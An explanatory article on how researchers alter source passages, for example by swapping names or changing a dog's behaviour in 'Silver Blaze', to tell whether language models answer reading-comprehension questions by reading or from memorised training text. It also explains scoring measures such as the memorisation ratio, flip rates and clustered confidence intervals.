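# Altering source passages to detect memorisation in reading-comprehension tests of language models

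## Why can a correct answer about a familiar passage mislead?

A reading-comprehension test gives a reader a passage and asks questions about it. Computer scientists use these tests to measure how well programs handle language. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is one of the best known. It contains more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every correct answer is a run of words in the paragraph. A program that scores well on SQuAD ought to be good at finding information in a text it is given.

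A correct answer about a familiar passage doesn't show that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, got the answer by reading the passage. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet and often including Wikipedia, so a model may have learned the passage or its facts before the test. It can then give the same answer by reading or by remembering. One way to tell the two apart is to change a key detail in the passage, so that reading gives one answer and remembering gives another. This kind of deliberate change is called an adversarial ablation, though most researchers use other names for it.

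### One answer, two possible sources

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, took 50 simple factual questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly without a passage, and used its answers as the passages. One item pairs the sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights" with a question about what Wollstonecraft fought for. Every model they tested (versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral) got a perfect or nearly perfect score. These scores are almost no evidence that the models read the passages, because ChatGPT had already answered the same questions without them.

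Researchers usually distinguish *parametric knowledge*, which a model stores in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from *contextual knowledge*, which it gets from the passage in the prompt. The two agree on a familiar passage, meaning one whose text or facts the model shows signs of knowing beforehand. A correct answer could therefore come from either source or from a mixture of them.

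### What models retain

*Memorisation* is a model's retention of its training text, either word for word (verbatim) or only in meaning (gist). A model with verbatim memory of a novel could continue a page exactly, while one with gist memory could say who dies in the last chapter but would get the sentences wrong. Either kind is enough to answer most comprehension questions without the passage.

Verbatim memory is the easier of the two to demonstrate. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, in which text is stored in the model, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text in its output. Researchers usually demonstrate memorisation through extraction. The matching stretch has to be long, because English is full of predictable phrases and a five-word match may be a coincidence. The customary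 minimum is 50 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), or about 37 words.

For famous books, the matches are far longer than that. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, a news report on the study, the team recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, counting only coherent blocks of at least 100 words. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. They could not get any of the models to begin reproducing it, so the Harry Potter text must have come from the weights.

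The same study extracted only 4.0% of the book from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. That figure reflects the refusal as much as what the model had memorised, and the researchers did not claim to have extracted all they could from any model. A model may also remember the gist of a text that it does not reproduce verbatim. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of *A Game of Thrones* by the study's measure, but The Decoder notes that its output still had the right characters in the right scenes, and even included the ice blades.

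However, how much training text a model can reproduce differs from how much it does reproduce. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two in three models whose complete training data is public. Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher when they prompted a model with the opening of a training document than with ordinary sentences from elsewhere. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much as with the openings, but most of that was licences, code and templates. A reading test on a familiar passage is more like prompting with an opening than with ordinary sentences, because the passage is itself training text and may cue recall. Still, evidence that a model has stored a book does not show that it used the stored copy to answer a given question.

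Getting a model to reproduce a passage during a reading test can't show whether it has memorised the passage, because the whole text is already in the prompt. Cooper gives the example of asking a chatbot to repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* when the prompt contains that line. The chatbot can simply copy it, so a correct response is not evidence of memorisation.

### Contaminated passages and contaminated answers

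Researchers call the presence of test material in a model's training data *contamination*. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish raw text contamination, where the model has seen the source text, from annotation contamination, where it has also seen the labels that people added to it. In a reading test, the labels are the correct answers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) draws the same distinction, using the terms "input" and "input-and-label" contamination. Sainz and colleagues consider an experiment completely invalid if the answers to the test items are in the training data. They treat exposure to the source text as a lesser problem, but a very common one, since Wikipedia is a frequent source of both training data and new datasets.

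*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a search for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, which left too few clean items for a useful comparison. In every overlap the researchers then inspected by hand, the source text was in the training data but the question and answer were not. They concluded that the model had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question.

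In a dataset like SQuAD, passage contamination can let a model answer even a new question correctly from memory, without relying on the passage it is given. If a question has an answer, that answer is a phrase in the passage, so a model that has memorised the passage has also memorised the answer. It then only needs to connect the question with the right piece of stored text, as it would for any other question of fact.

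### Taking the passage away

The obvious check is to withhold the passage and see whether the system can still answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this for five popular datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They complained that papers in the field rarely reported how well a system could do while ignoring the passage or the question, and they set out to measure this.

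Their systems needed some input in both places, so they corrupted the part they wanted to withhold. To remove the question, they assigned questions to passages at random. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random text, and where a system had to pick its answer out of the passage they scattered the candidate answers through the gibberish. Some of their results:

| Test | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
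|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (news, strict setting) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the others are percentages correct. The last row comes from a weaker system than the row above it, but it is the most damaging result, because the system filled in missing verbs slightly better without the twenty sentences of story it was supposed to read. SQuAD and the CNN dataset fared better. The CNN dataset replaces every name with an anonymous marker so that a system cannot rely on what it has learned about particular people. Who-did-What kept its names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the systems had memorised facts about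 the people in the news.

These numbers do not apply to language models. The systems of 2018 learned mostly from each dataset's own training items, so a high question-only score meant that the answers could be inferred from the questions. SQuAD's 4% shows that its answers could not, but it does not show how well a model trained on Wikipedia would answer without the passage.

The procedure carries over to language models in a simpler form, in which the tester asks the question and leaves out the passage. The score is a useful baseline because it shows roughly how many items the model can answer without reading. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural* (2025), a study of how models perform when editors revise Wikipedia passages, uses this procedure to exclude every item that a model answers correctly without the passage.

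Such a filter can wrongly mark an item as familiar when the model guesses correctly. It can also miss a familiar item if the model fails on the question alone but recalls the answer once it sees the passage, much as the opening of a document can prompt recall of the rest. Even a perfectly accurate baseline would only show what the model does without the passage, not what it does when it has both the passage and the memory. A model that knows what Wollstonecraft fought for may still take its answer from the passage. Excluding familiar items is sensible for studying reading in isolation, but it removes every case in which reading and remembering compete.

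### Changing the passage instead

Altering a passage can make its answer differ from the one a model may have memorised. Basmov and colleagues did this with the Wollstonecraft item by replacing women's rights with immigrants' rights in the passage, without changing the question. This is an *answer-changing edit* because the question now has a different correct answer. The *original answer* is "women's rights", which was correct before the edit. The *edited answer* is "immigrants' rights", which is correct after it. Any other response, including one that says the passage doesn't give the answer, is an *other answer*. An *answer-preserving* edit keeps the correct answer the same, for instance by rewording the sentence but still saying that Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.

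*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same logic to mathematics problems that models sometimes solved without writing out any working. The models had either computed the answers silently or remembered them. If a model is remembering, its answer should stay largely the same after a small edit that alters the problem's meaning, whereas a model that is reasoning should adapt. If the problem is only paraphrased, a model that is reasoning should give the same answer, but one that is remembering may stumble because the wording no longer matches what it stored.

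If a model still gives the original answer after an edit has changed the correct one, that is evidence that it is relying on memory. It is weaker evidence of poor reading because, as Basmov and colleagues point out, a model may understand the altered text and still answer from parametric knowledge. For that reason, they prefer to measure comprehension with passages about invented people and things.

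Both words in "adversarial ablation" can be misread. In machine learning, an ablation normally removes something to find out how much it contributed. Kaushik and Lipton use the word for cutting down the passage, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses it for deleting whole classes of words, such as every noun. Altering a passage instead removes the agreement between the passage and the model's memory of it, without leaving any text missing. "Adversarial" means that someone chose the change to expose a particular weakness, and doesn't imply that there is an attacker.

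The full phrase does not appear to be an established term for altered passages. Papers on the subject more often use *knowledge conflict* when the passage contradicts what the model has stored, and call the altered text a *counterfactual* passage or instance. *Entity substitution* is narrower and means swapping one name for another.

### Edits that should leave the answer alone

The word "adversarial" in older work on reading comprehension probably refers to a different experiment. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and left the rest unchanged. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This concerns another player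 and another game, so the correct answer is still Elway, but a leading system of the day switched its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random from those that human checkers had approved.

Jia and Liang define an adversary broadly enough to cover both edits that preserve the answer and edits that change it. The adversary takes a passage, question and answer and returns a new version of all three. A human must accept the new answer as correct, and the new item must stay close to the original. In their own experiments the answer always stayed the same, which is the main difference from an adversarial ablation. Their added sentences test whether a system can ignore irrelevant text, while an answer-changing edit tests whether it notices a relevant change.

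*Overstability* means keeping an answer that should change, as when a model still says "women's rights" after the edit. *Oversensitivity* means changing an answer without good reason, as when a model drops the correct answer because of a harmless paraphrase. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues call the first failure undersensitivity. They provoked it by altering the question instead of the passage, searching for changes of meaning that did not change a system's answer.

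The terms come from Jia and Liang, who use them a little differently. Under the definitions above, which depend only on the answer, the switch from Elway to Jeff Dean looks like oversensitivity, since the answer changed when it should not have. Jia and Liang call it overstability, because the system treated a sentence about the wrong player in the wrong game as if it meant the same as the right one. The systems they tested had little stored knowledge of the world, so insensitivity to a change of meaning can come from careless word-matching as well as from memory.

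## How is an altered passage made?

The Wollstonecraft passage was a single sentence, so changing one word was enough. In a longer passage the answer may appear several times, or it may follow from details that never state it. A tester who wants to alter such a passage has seven things to do:

1. Choose a passage and a question whose answer depends on one detail.
2. Check that the model already knows the passage.
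3. Find the detail that fixes the answer.
4. Choose a replacement for that detail.
5. Carry the change through every other sentence that depends on it.
6. Write the new correct answer.
7. Have people confirm that the altered passage is coherent and that they can answer the question from it.

Published studies don't always follow every step, often because they make altered passages for some other purpose, such as training a model.

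### Checking that the model knows the passage

A model that was not trained on the original passage cannot have memorised it. It will therefore almost never give the original answer, which will look like careful reading.

A thorough set of familiarity checks comes from a study with the opposite aim. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, stopped stories 50 to 70% of the way through, had language models play the characters from there, and compared the results with what the authors had written. A model that remembered the real ending would have spoiled the comparison, so they wanted stories that no model knew. They chose twenty short stories from 2026 fiction magazines and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, then ran five probes on each story with each of six models:

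| Probe | What the model gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The opening 300 words | Identify the work |
| Masked names | A 50-word passage with one character's name blanked out | Fill in the name |
| Continuation | A run of 60 words | Give the exact words that come next |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | Predict the ending |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Show whether it knows the story |

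They scored the continuation probe by counting matching four-word runs and measuring the longest matching stretch. They kept a story only if no probe gave evidence that any model had memorised the text.

A tester who wants familiar passages can use the same probes and keep the passages that test positive, but false positives then do more harm. Zhang and colleagues reviewed every positive result by hand and decided that none showed memorisation. Some came from names that are easy to guess, some from scene headings that the scripts repeat, and some from technical faults that disappeared on a second run. They replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names. A false positive could at most make them discard a usable story, whereas it would make a tester selecting familiar passages include one the model has never seen.

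It therefore helps to know how often a model succeeds by luck. *Speak, Memory* (2023), which introduced the masked-name probe as "name cloze", limits guessing by using passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain no other names. In *OWL* (2025), Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues ran their probes on newly published books as well as on 20 well-known novels to estimate how well models do by chance.

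They also found that recognising a book is much easier than supplying a detail from it. They translated short passages from the novels into six languages in which they could find no published translation, including Yoruba and Tahitian. OpenAI's GPT-4o still named the right book and author for 69.4% of the translated passages, but it filled in the missing character name only 6.3% of the time. A model that passes the recognition probe may therefore not have memorised the detail that the tester plans to change.

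The most direct check is to ask the test question without the passage, as in the baseline described earlier, and keep the items that the model gets right. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for one test, contradicting only facts that the model had already given correctly without the passage. For a story, the nearest equivalent is the ending probe, but a model can often guess how a romance will end. Zhang and colleagues attributed such correct predictions to genre convention and kept the stories. A tester selecting familiar stories should also discount these predictions, and look for correct details that nobody could predict from the genre.

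### Making the change

An edit can change the correct answer by altering a detail that the answer depends on, rather than the answer itself. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, give the example of a football report in which Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scored from 23. The question is who scored the farthest goal. Adding "almost" before "curled in" changes the answer from Daniel to Collins, although the sentence about Collins stays the same.

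A replacement name or value should be of the same type as the original. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) rename people as people and cities as cities, and they make sure that a renamed university still sounds like a university. Longpre and colleagues' rules for entity substitution also take account of type. The replacement can be real or invented. A real one reads more naturally, but a model may guess it or already associate it with the subject, whereas an invented one is very unlikely to come from anywhere except the passage.

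Every sentence that depends on the altered detail then has to change too. Several research teams leave this to a language model. *COFFEQA* (2026), a method for producing training data, prompts the model to replace every occurrence of the old answer and any reference that depends on it grammatically, and to leave the rest of the passage unchanged. If a man's name becomes a woman's, for instance, "he" has to become "she". LastingBench, a method for repairing contaminated tests, also uses automatic rewriting. Names that contain an altered name have to change as well. In Gu and colleagues' invented world, Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

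These rules would miss a sentence that implies the old answer without using any of its words. Suppose an editor changes a scientist's birth year from 1879 to 1899. If a later sentence gives the scientist's age in 1905 as 26, a reader can still work out the original year. A search for "1879" won't find that sentence, so someone has to read the whole passage with the question in mind.

Some researchers instead choose the new answer first and then have a model write a passage to support it. *TokenMem* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions in science and medicine. It takes one of the wrong options as the new answer and has a model write 150 to 200 words in the style of an encyclopedia, changing only the key facts from what a correct passage would contain. It checks that the passage clearly supports the new answer and does not accidentally support the old one. A tester who checks only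 for support of the new answer can miss a leftover clue to the old one, like the scientist's age.

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2022) alters the question instead of the passage. Its program breaks a question into the steps needed to answer it, changes those steps, and generates a new question with a new answer. The program produced thousands of items without human help. This method is less useful for telling whether a model is using the passage it was given or remembering it, because a model that has memorised the passage can answer new questions about it.

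### Who should check the result?

A language model can both write and check altered passages. For *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o wrote false answers and then made up reference texts to support them. A fresh GPT-4o chat, with no record of the earlier one, checked whether each answer was consistent with its text. The final set had 29,000 examples and cost $77.83 to generate.

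A model is a questionable judge here, though, because it may know the original and fail to notice a gap in the altered passage that its memory fills. People are slower but can judge whether a human reader would reach the new answer. Their accuracy also shows how high a score one can reasonably expect from a model. When Schlegel and colleagues gave 100 of their altered football reports to crowd workers, the workers answered 87% correctly, with a margin of error of 7 points.

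The checkers should answer from the altered passage without seeing the original. If the story is famous, it would be better to find checkers who haven't read it, since those who have could answer from memory. All checkers should also mark any sentence that seems to support a different answer, because it may be a clue left over from the original.

### What each kind of edit can detect

The choice of edit determines what a wrong answer can mean.

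| Edit | Example | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name, number or date | A different year of birth | Recall of one specific fact | A model can copy the new value without understanding much else |
| Changed event or relation | A dog barks instead of staying silent | Recall of a plot or conclusion that no longer follows | Other sentences may still support the old conclusion |
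| Negation or other small change of meaning | "Almost scored" instead of "scored" | Failure to notice a change that leaves the wording nearly intact | Careless reading produces the original answer even without memory |
| Answer-preserving edit | A paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence | Dependence on the exact wording, or difficulty with edited text in general | Reading and remembering give the same answer |
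| Replacement of every entity | Invented names throughout | How much the model gains from knowing the real names | Memory and passage no longer compete |

Changing a name or date is the easiest edit to make and to score, because the original and edited answers are both short and distinct. It mostly tests whether a model can find a value in a text. Changing an event makes the test harder, because the model has to work out what follows from the new event. It also takes more editing, since the editor has to rewrite everything that followed from the old one.

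Schlegel and colleagues' experiment gives reason to be careful with small changes of meaning. They used six types of edit, each adding one to four words. Besides "almost curled in", the edits included saying that a player "couldn't curl in" the ball, "lacked the nerve" to do so, or was "prevented from" doing so. Every item had three versions: the original, the altered report, and a control without the edited sentence. The control has the same correct answer as the altered report. If a system answers the original and the control correctly but fails on the altered report, the small edit is probably to blame, because the system can evidently handle the question and the style of writing.

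The twelve types of system tested, all older than today's chatbots, did badly. On items where a system got both the original and the control right, it also got the altered version right 19% of the time on average. The best result was 40%. Systems had the most trouble with "almost" and similar adverbs. In 82% of the mistakes, the system gave the original answer.

That pattern can't be evidence of memorisation here, because a program generated the football reports from templates for the experiment. On a familiar passage, it would look like strong evidence. The systems seem to have ignored the added words, and Schlegel and colleagues suggest that little in the training datasets taught them to do otherwise. They examined 647 existing questions where an expression such as "almost" stood near the answer, and found only one where it would have changed the answer. A system trained on a large set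 of their altered examples scored 98% on the same measure, so the task was learnable.

A tester who negates a sentence in a familiar passage, for example by adding "almost", should therefore make the same edit in an invented one. If the model ignores the edit in both passages, poor reading is enough to explain the result. If it ignores the edit mainly in the familiar passage, memory is a better explanation.

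An answer-preserving edit is a useful control because it can show how much editing by itself lowers a model's score, though it can't show where an answer came from. If the score falls as much after a harmless paraphrase as after a changed fact, the fall is weak evidence of memorisation. Jia and Liang's added sentences are a harsher version of this control, since they were written to mislead.

Replacing every entity in a factual passage removes most of what a model could remember about it. Gu and colleagues generated two sets of documents from the same database of facts, identical except that one uses real names and the other invented ones. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, becomes Caleb Ardent. General knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, is equally useful in both sets, and only knowledge attached to the real names is lost. The difference in scores therefore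 estimates how much that knowledge helps. MemoReason's templates serve a similar purpose. The method doesn't detect when a model gives a memorised answer, because the model has no stored answer about Caleb Ardent.

Changing names may also work less well for stories. Srivastava and colleagues found that masking a character's name, or even shuffling all the words in a passage, only modestly reduced models' ability to identify the book. A model might well recognise a famous plot after an editor has renamed every character.

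### Two copies with one invented value

An original passage and its altered version differ in more than the edited fact. The original is familiar and was written in one piece, whereas the altered version is new and may read a little oddly. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by altering both passages.

The altered passages were made to test a way of converting a document into a small set of extra weights, so that a model could answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The test had to show that the answers came from the document and not from what the model already knew. Each passage came from an existing reading test, and one fact that contained an answer, such as a name, number or date, was chosen from it. Two copies were then made, each with a different invented value of the same type in place of that fact. If the passage named the architect of a bridge, one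 copy might name Tarvin Olsk and the other Merrel Dovane. The model answers the same question separately for each copy.

Neither value is in the model's memory, and the copies are otherwise identical. If a model answers "Olsk" for one and "Dovane" for the other, its answer must depend on the name in the passage. Zhong and colleagues report how often the model gives the value from the copy it received, how often it gives the value from the other copy, and how often it gets both copies of a pair right.

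They also ran the test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in the ordinary way, with the passage in the prompt. With no passage, the model gave the right value 0.4% of the time. With the passage, it gave the right value 93.8% of the time and got both copies right in 88.6% of pairs. It gave the other copy's value in only 0.2% of answers.

These figures imply that in about 10% of pairs the model got one copy right and the other wrong. The passage and question were the same, so the invented value must have made the difference. Perhaps some values looked like mistakes or were hard to reproduce exactly. A tester who makes only one altered version of each passage can't tell whether a failure is due to the passage or to the particular value chosen.

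This design is better for showing that a model reads the passage than for detecting what it remembers. If the model names the bridge's real architect, the answer counts as wrong in both copies, like any other mistake, so a tester interested in memory has to count original answers separately. Zhong and colleagues did so in their test of well-known facts, where the passage contradicted something the model had answered correctly on its own. With the passage in the prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the edited answer 84.7% of the time and the original answer 11.9% of the time. The two tests used different edits, so the lower score in this one doesn't cleanly measure the effect of memory.

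### A worked example: the dog in "Silver Blaze"

The following example is constructed for illustration. In Doyle's *Silver Blaze*, a Sherlock Holmes story collected in 1894, someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night. A dog is in the stable, but the two lads asleep in the loft hear nothing. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, who turns out to be John Straker, the horse's trainer.

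The question is what the dog's behaviour suggests about the person who took the horse. In the original, the answer is that the dog knew this person. In the altered version, the dog barks and wakes the lads, so the answer becomes that the person was probably a stranger. Before making the edit, the tester should ask the model what Holmes concluded from the dog's behaviour, without showing it the text. The story is famous, but the model may not remember this part.

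Changing the dog's behaviour affects sentences in several places:

| In the story | In the altered version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In the evening Hunter, the lad on guard, unlooses the dog to chase off a stranger | No change | Both versions need a dog in the stable |
| The lads in the loft hear nothing because they are "sound sleepers" | The barking wakes the lads, who assume that Hunter will deal with it and go back to sleep | The lads need a reason for not coming down |
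| Inspector Gregory remarks: "The dog did nothing in the night-time" | Gregory remarks that the dog barked furiously | This line states the edited detail |
| Holmes replies that this was "the curious incident" | Holmes replies that the barking is important | A dog that barks at an intruder isn't curious |
| Holmes explains that the dog didn't bark enough to wake the lads | Holmes explains that the dog barked loudly enough to wake them | This line repeats the edited detail |
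| Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor well, and names Straker | The tester cuts this from both versions | It states the original answer |

Suppose the editor rewrites Gregory's remark so that the dog barks furiously, but forgets to change the detail that the lads hear nothing. A reader might put this down to the lads' heavy sleep, or might decide that the barking can't have amounted to much and that the dog probably knew the visitor after all. If a model reaches the second answer by reasoning from the altered passage, the tester would still count it as a sign of memory. The problem is worse if Holmes's conclusion stays in, because the model can then copy the original answer from the page.

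An editor can also spoil the item by making the new answer too explicit. If the new sentence says that the dog "barked at the stranger", the model can copy that answer without inferring anything.

The full story contains clues besides the dog that point to Straker or his household. Straker's wife sees him dressing at one in the morning to go down to the stables. Holmes also suspects the household because somebody put opium in Hunter's supper, a curry strong enough to hide the taste, and no outsider could have arranged for the family to have curry that night. With these clues, a barking dog would make the story inconsistent, and Straker would still be the best suspect. The tester would do better to use a short extract that leaves out the curry and Mrs Straker's account. The original version needs the same cuts so that the two versions differ only in the dog.

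Even a clean edit leaves some doubt about the answer, because dogs sometimes bark at people they know. People who haven't read the story should try the question first. If many of them don't conclude that the visitor was a stranger, the tester needs to strengthen the clue, perhaps by stating in both versions that the dog never barks at anyone from the household.

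## How are the answers before and after compared?

The tester asks the model the same question about the original and altered passages, in separate conversations, and compares the answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for this that several later studies have used. One of its passages says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the question is whom the US fought in World War I. In the altered passage, Taiwan replaces Germany.

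### Sorting the answers

An answer to the altered passage has one of three outcomes, and none of them has only one possible cause:

| Outcome | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Germany | Recall, a failure to notice the edit, or a clue left over from the original |
| Edited answer | Taiwan | Reading, or at least copying the right phrase |
| Other answer | Japan, or "the passage doesn't say" | Misreading, a guess, a refusal, or a good answer that the scoring missed |

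Longpre and colleagues scored by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the expected one, apart from details such as capital letters. They then read 40 of the answers scored as "other" for passages where a name, number or date had been replaced with another of the same type. One in five had been misclassified, because 12.5% were the edited answer in different words and 7.5% were the original answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Another 47.5% were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage.

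Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, reduce such failures by having a language model check whether each answer that fails the exact match means the same as the correct one. The model agreed with a human annotator on all 200 answers in a trial. For an altered passage, the tester should have each response checked against both the original and the edited answer. It's also worth deciding in advance how to count a response that gives both, for example "Taiwan according to the passage, although it was really Germany".

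Longpre and colleagues count only items that the model answered correctly on the original passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, do the same because they see no need to alter a passage if the model already gets the question wrong. Together with a requirement that the answer be a name, number or date, this rule removed 70 to 80% of the items in one of their datasets and about 60% in the other. It also leaves each system with its own set of questions, so differences between systems' results partly reflect differences in the questions.

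The rule also guarantees 100% accuracy on the original passages. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky, and the model would get some of them wrong on a second attempt with the same passage. A fall from 100% therefore overstates the effect of the edit.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcomes in a single number, the *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + edited answers)

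Suppose a model answers questions about 100 altered passages and gives 12 original, 68 edited and 20 other answers. The ratio of original answers to original and edited answers combined is 12/80, or 15%. Its accuracy on the altered passages is 68%, since only the edited answers are correct.

The 20 other answers do not affect the ratio. A second model that gave 3 original, 17 edited and 80 other answers would also have a ratio of 15%, although it got only 17% of the questions right. Its ratio would be very unreliable because it would depend on just 20 answers.

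In real systems too, the ratio can miss most of the change in a system's answers. Chen and colleagues trained a question-answering system with 20 passages per question, found by a search program, then replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passages. When the system received one passage per question, it gave the original answer 1.2% of the time and the edited answer 70.6% of the time. When it received 20, the figures were 1.0% and 50.0%. The ratio rose only from 1.6% to 2.0%, while the share of other answers rose from about 28% to 49%.

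*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a low ratio can mean either that the model knew the original answer and followed the passage anyway, or that it never knew it. Counting only items that the model first answered correctly does not solve this, because the model could have found the answer in the original passage. Asking the question without any passage, as Zhong and colleagues did for their well-known facts, is a better filter.

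Du and colleagues propose a *susceptibility score*, which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. They put many different statements before the same question and measure how much knowing the statement reduces the uncertainty about the answer. This is the mutual information between statement and answer. A score of zero means that the statement makes no difference. Questions with a high memorisation ratio had low scores, but questions with a low ratio had scores ranging from low to high, so the score can distinguish between questions with similarly low ratios. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which Du and colleagues had to approximate from the first token of the answer.

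The simplest remedy is to report all three outcomes next to the ratio, along with the model's accuracy when it has no passage.

### The paired gap and flips

The *paired gap* is accuracy on the original passages minus accuracy on the altered ones, calculated question by question and then averaged. If there are several altered versions of a passage, the tester first averages over them. Tighidet and colleagues made ten fictitious versions of each passage. A model that answers a question correctly on the original and on seven of the ten versions has a gap of 0.3 for that question. (They subtract the other way round, so their drops appear as negative numbers.)

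Using the same questions for the original and altered passages matters because questions differ in difficulty. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for comparing real and invented passages that came with different questions. The invented set may simply have been harder.

Neither accuracy nor the gap in accuracy between the original and altered versions is enough by itself. The gap can be small because a model reads well or because it does badly on both versions. In Tighidet and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, a gap of 1.4 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a gap of 3.4 points. Claude was much more accurate on both versions, but its error rate rose by 78%, compared with only 6% for Llama.

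An average gap also hides movement in both directions. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Right on altered | Wrong on altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Wrong on original | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The gap is 10 points because the model lost 12 correct answers and gained 2. Tighidet and colleagues use the term *forward flip rate* for the share of correct answers that become wrong after the edit. Here it is 12/82, or 14.6%. The *mirror flip rate* is the share of correct answers on the altered passages that were wrong on the originals, here 2/72, or 2.8%. The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap.

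Memory of the original can't explain why a model does better after the edit, so the mirror rate gives a rough idea of how much answers change for other reasons. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, had a gap of 5.3 points in Tighidet and colleagues' test, but its forward and mirror rates were 16.9% and 11.0%. Many of its answers therefore changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A study that counts only items the model first answered correctly measures only the forward flips. In the invented results above, it would report a drop of 14.6 points instead of 10.

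### When several questions share a passage

A gap in scores measured on a limited number of questions is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The usual formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is wrong when several of them are about the same passage, because a model may miss them all if the passage is hard to follow. One clumsy edit to a passage can also spoil every question about it.

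Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much shared passages matter in ordinary reading tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or roughly 16 per passage. Allowing for the shared passages made its standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, about three times as large. RACE-H has about three questions per passage, and its standard error grew by only 10%.

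One solution is to resample whole passages, as Tighidet and colleagues do. With 100 passages, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 passages at random from the 100 in the test, allowing the same passage to come up more than once.
2. For each draw, keep all the questions about the passage and the answers to both its original and its altered versions.
3. Calculate the paired gap.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

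Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each. The model answers every question correctly on the originals, but on the altered versions it misses all five questions about two passages and gets the rest right, so its score drops by 10 percentage points. If the tester resamples individual questions, the interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 16 points, which looks like firm evidence of an effect. Resampling whole passages gives an interval from 0 to 25 points. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because all the evidence comes from two passages, and both may have been badly edited.

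Miller also gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference when questions come in groups. For each passage, the tester subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results, and squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's approach with a statistical model that assumes answers are equally correlated within every passage. That assumption is doubtful here, because a bad edit makes the answers about one passage more correlated without affecting the answers about others.

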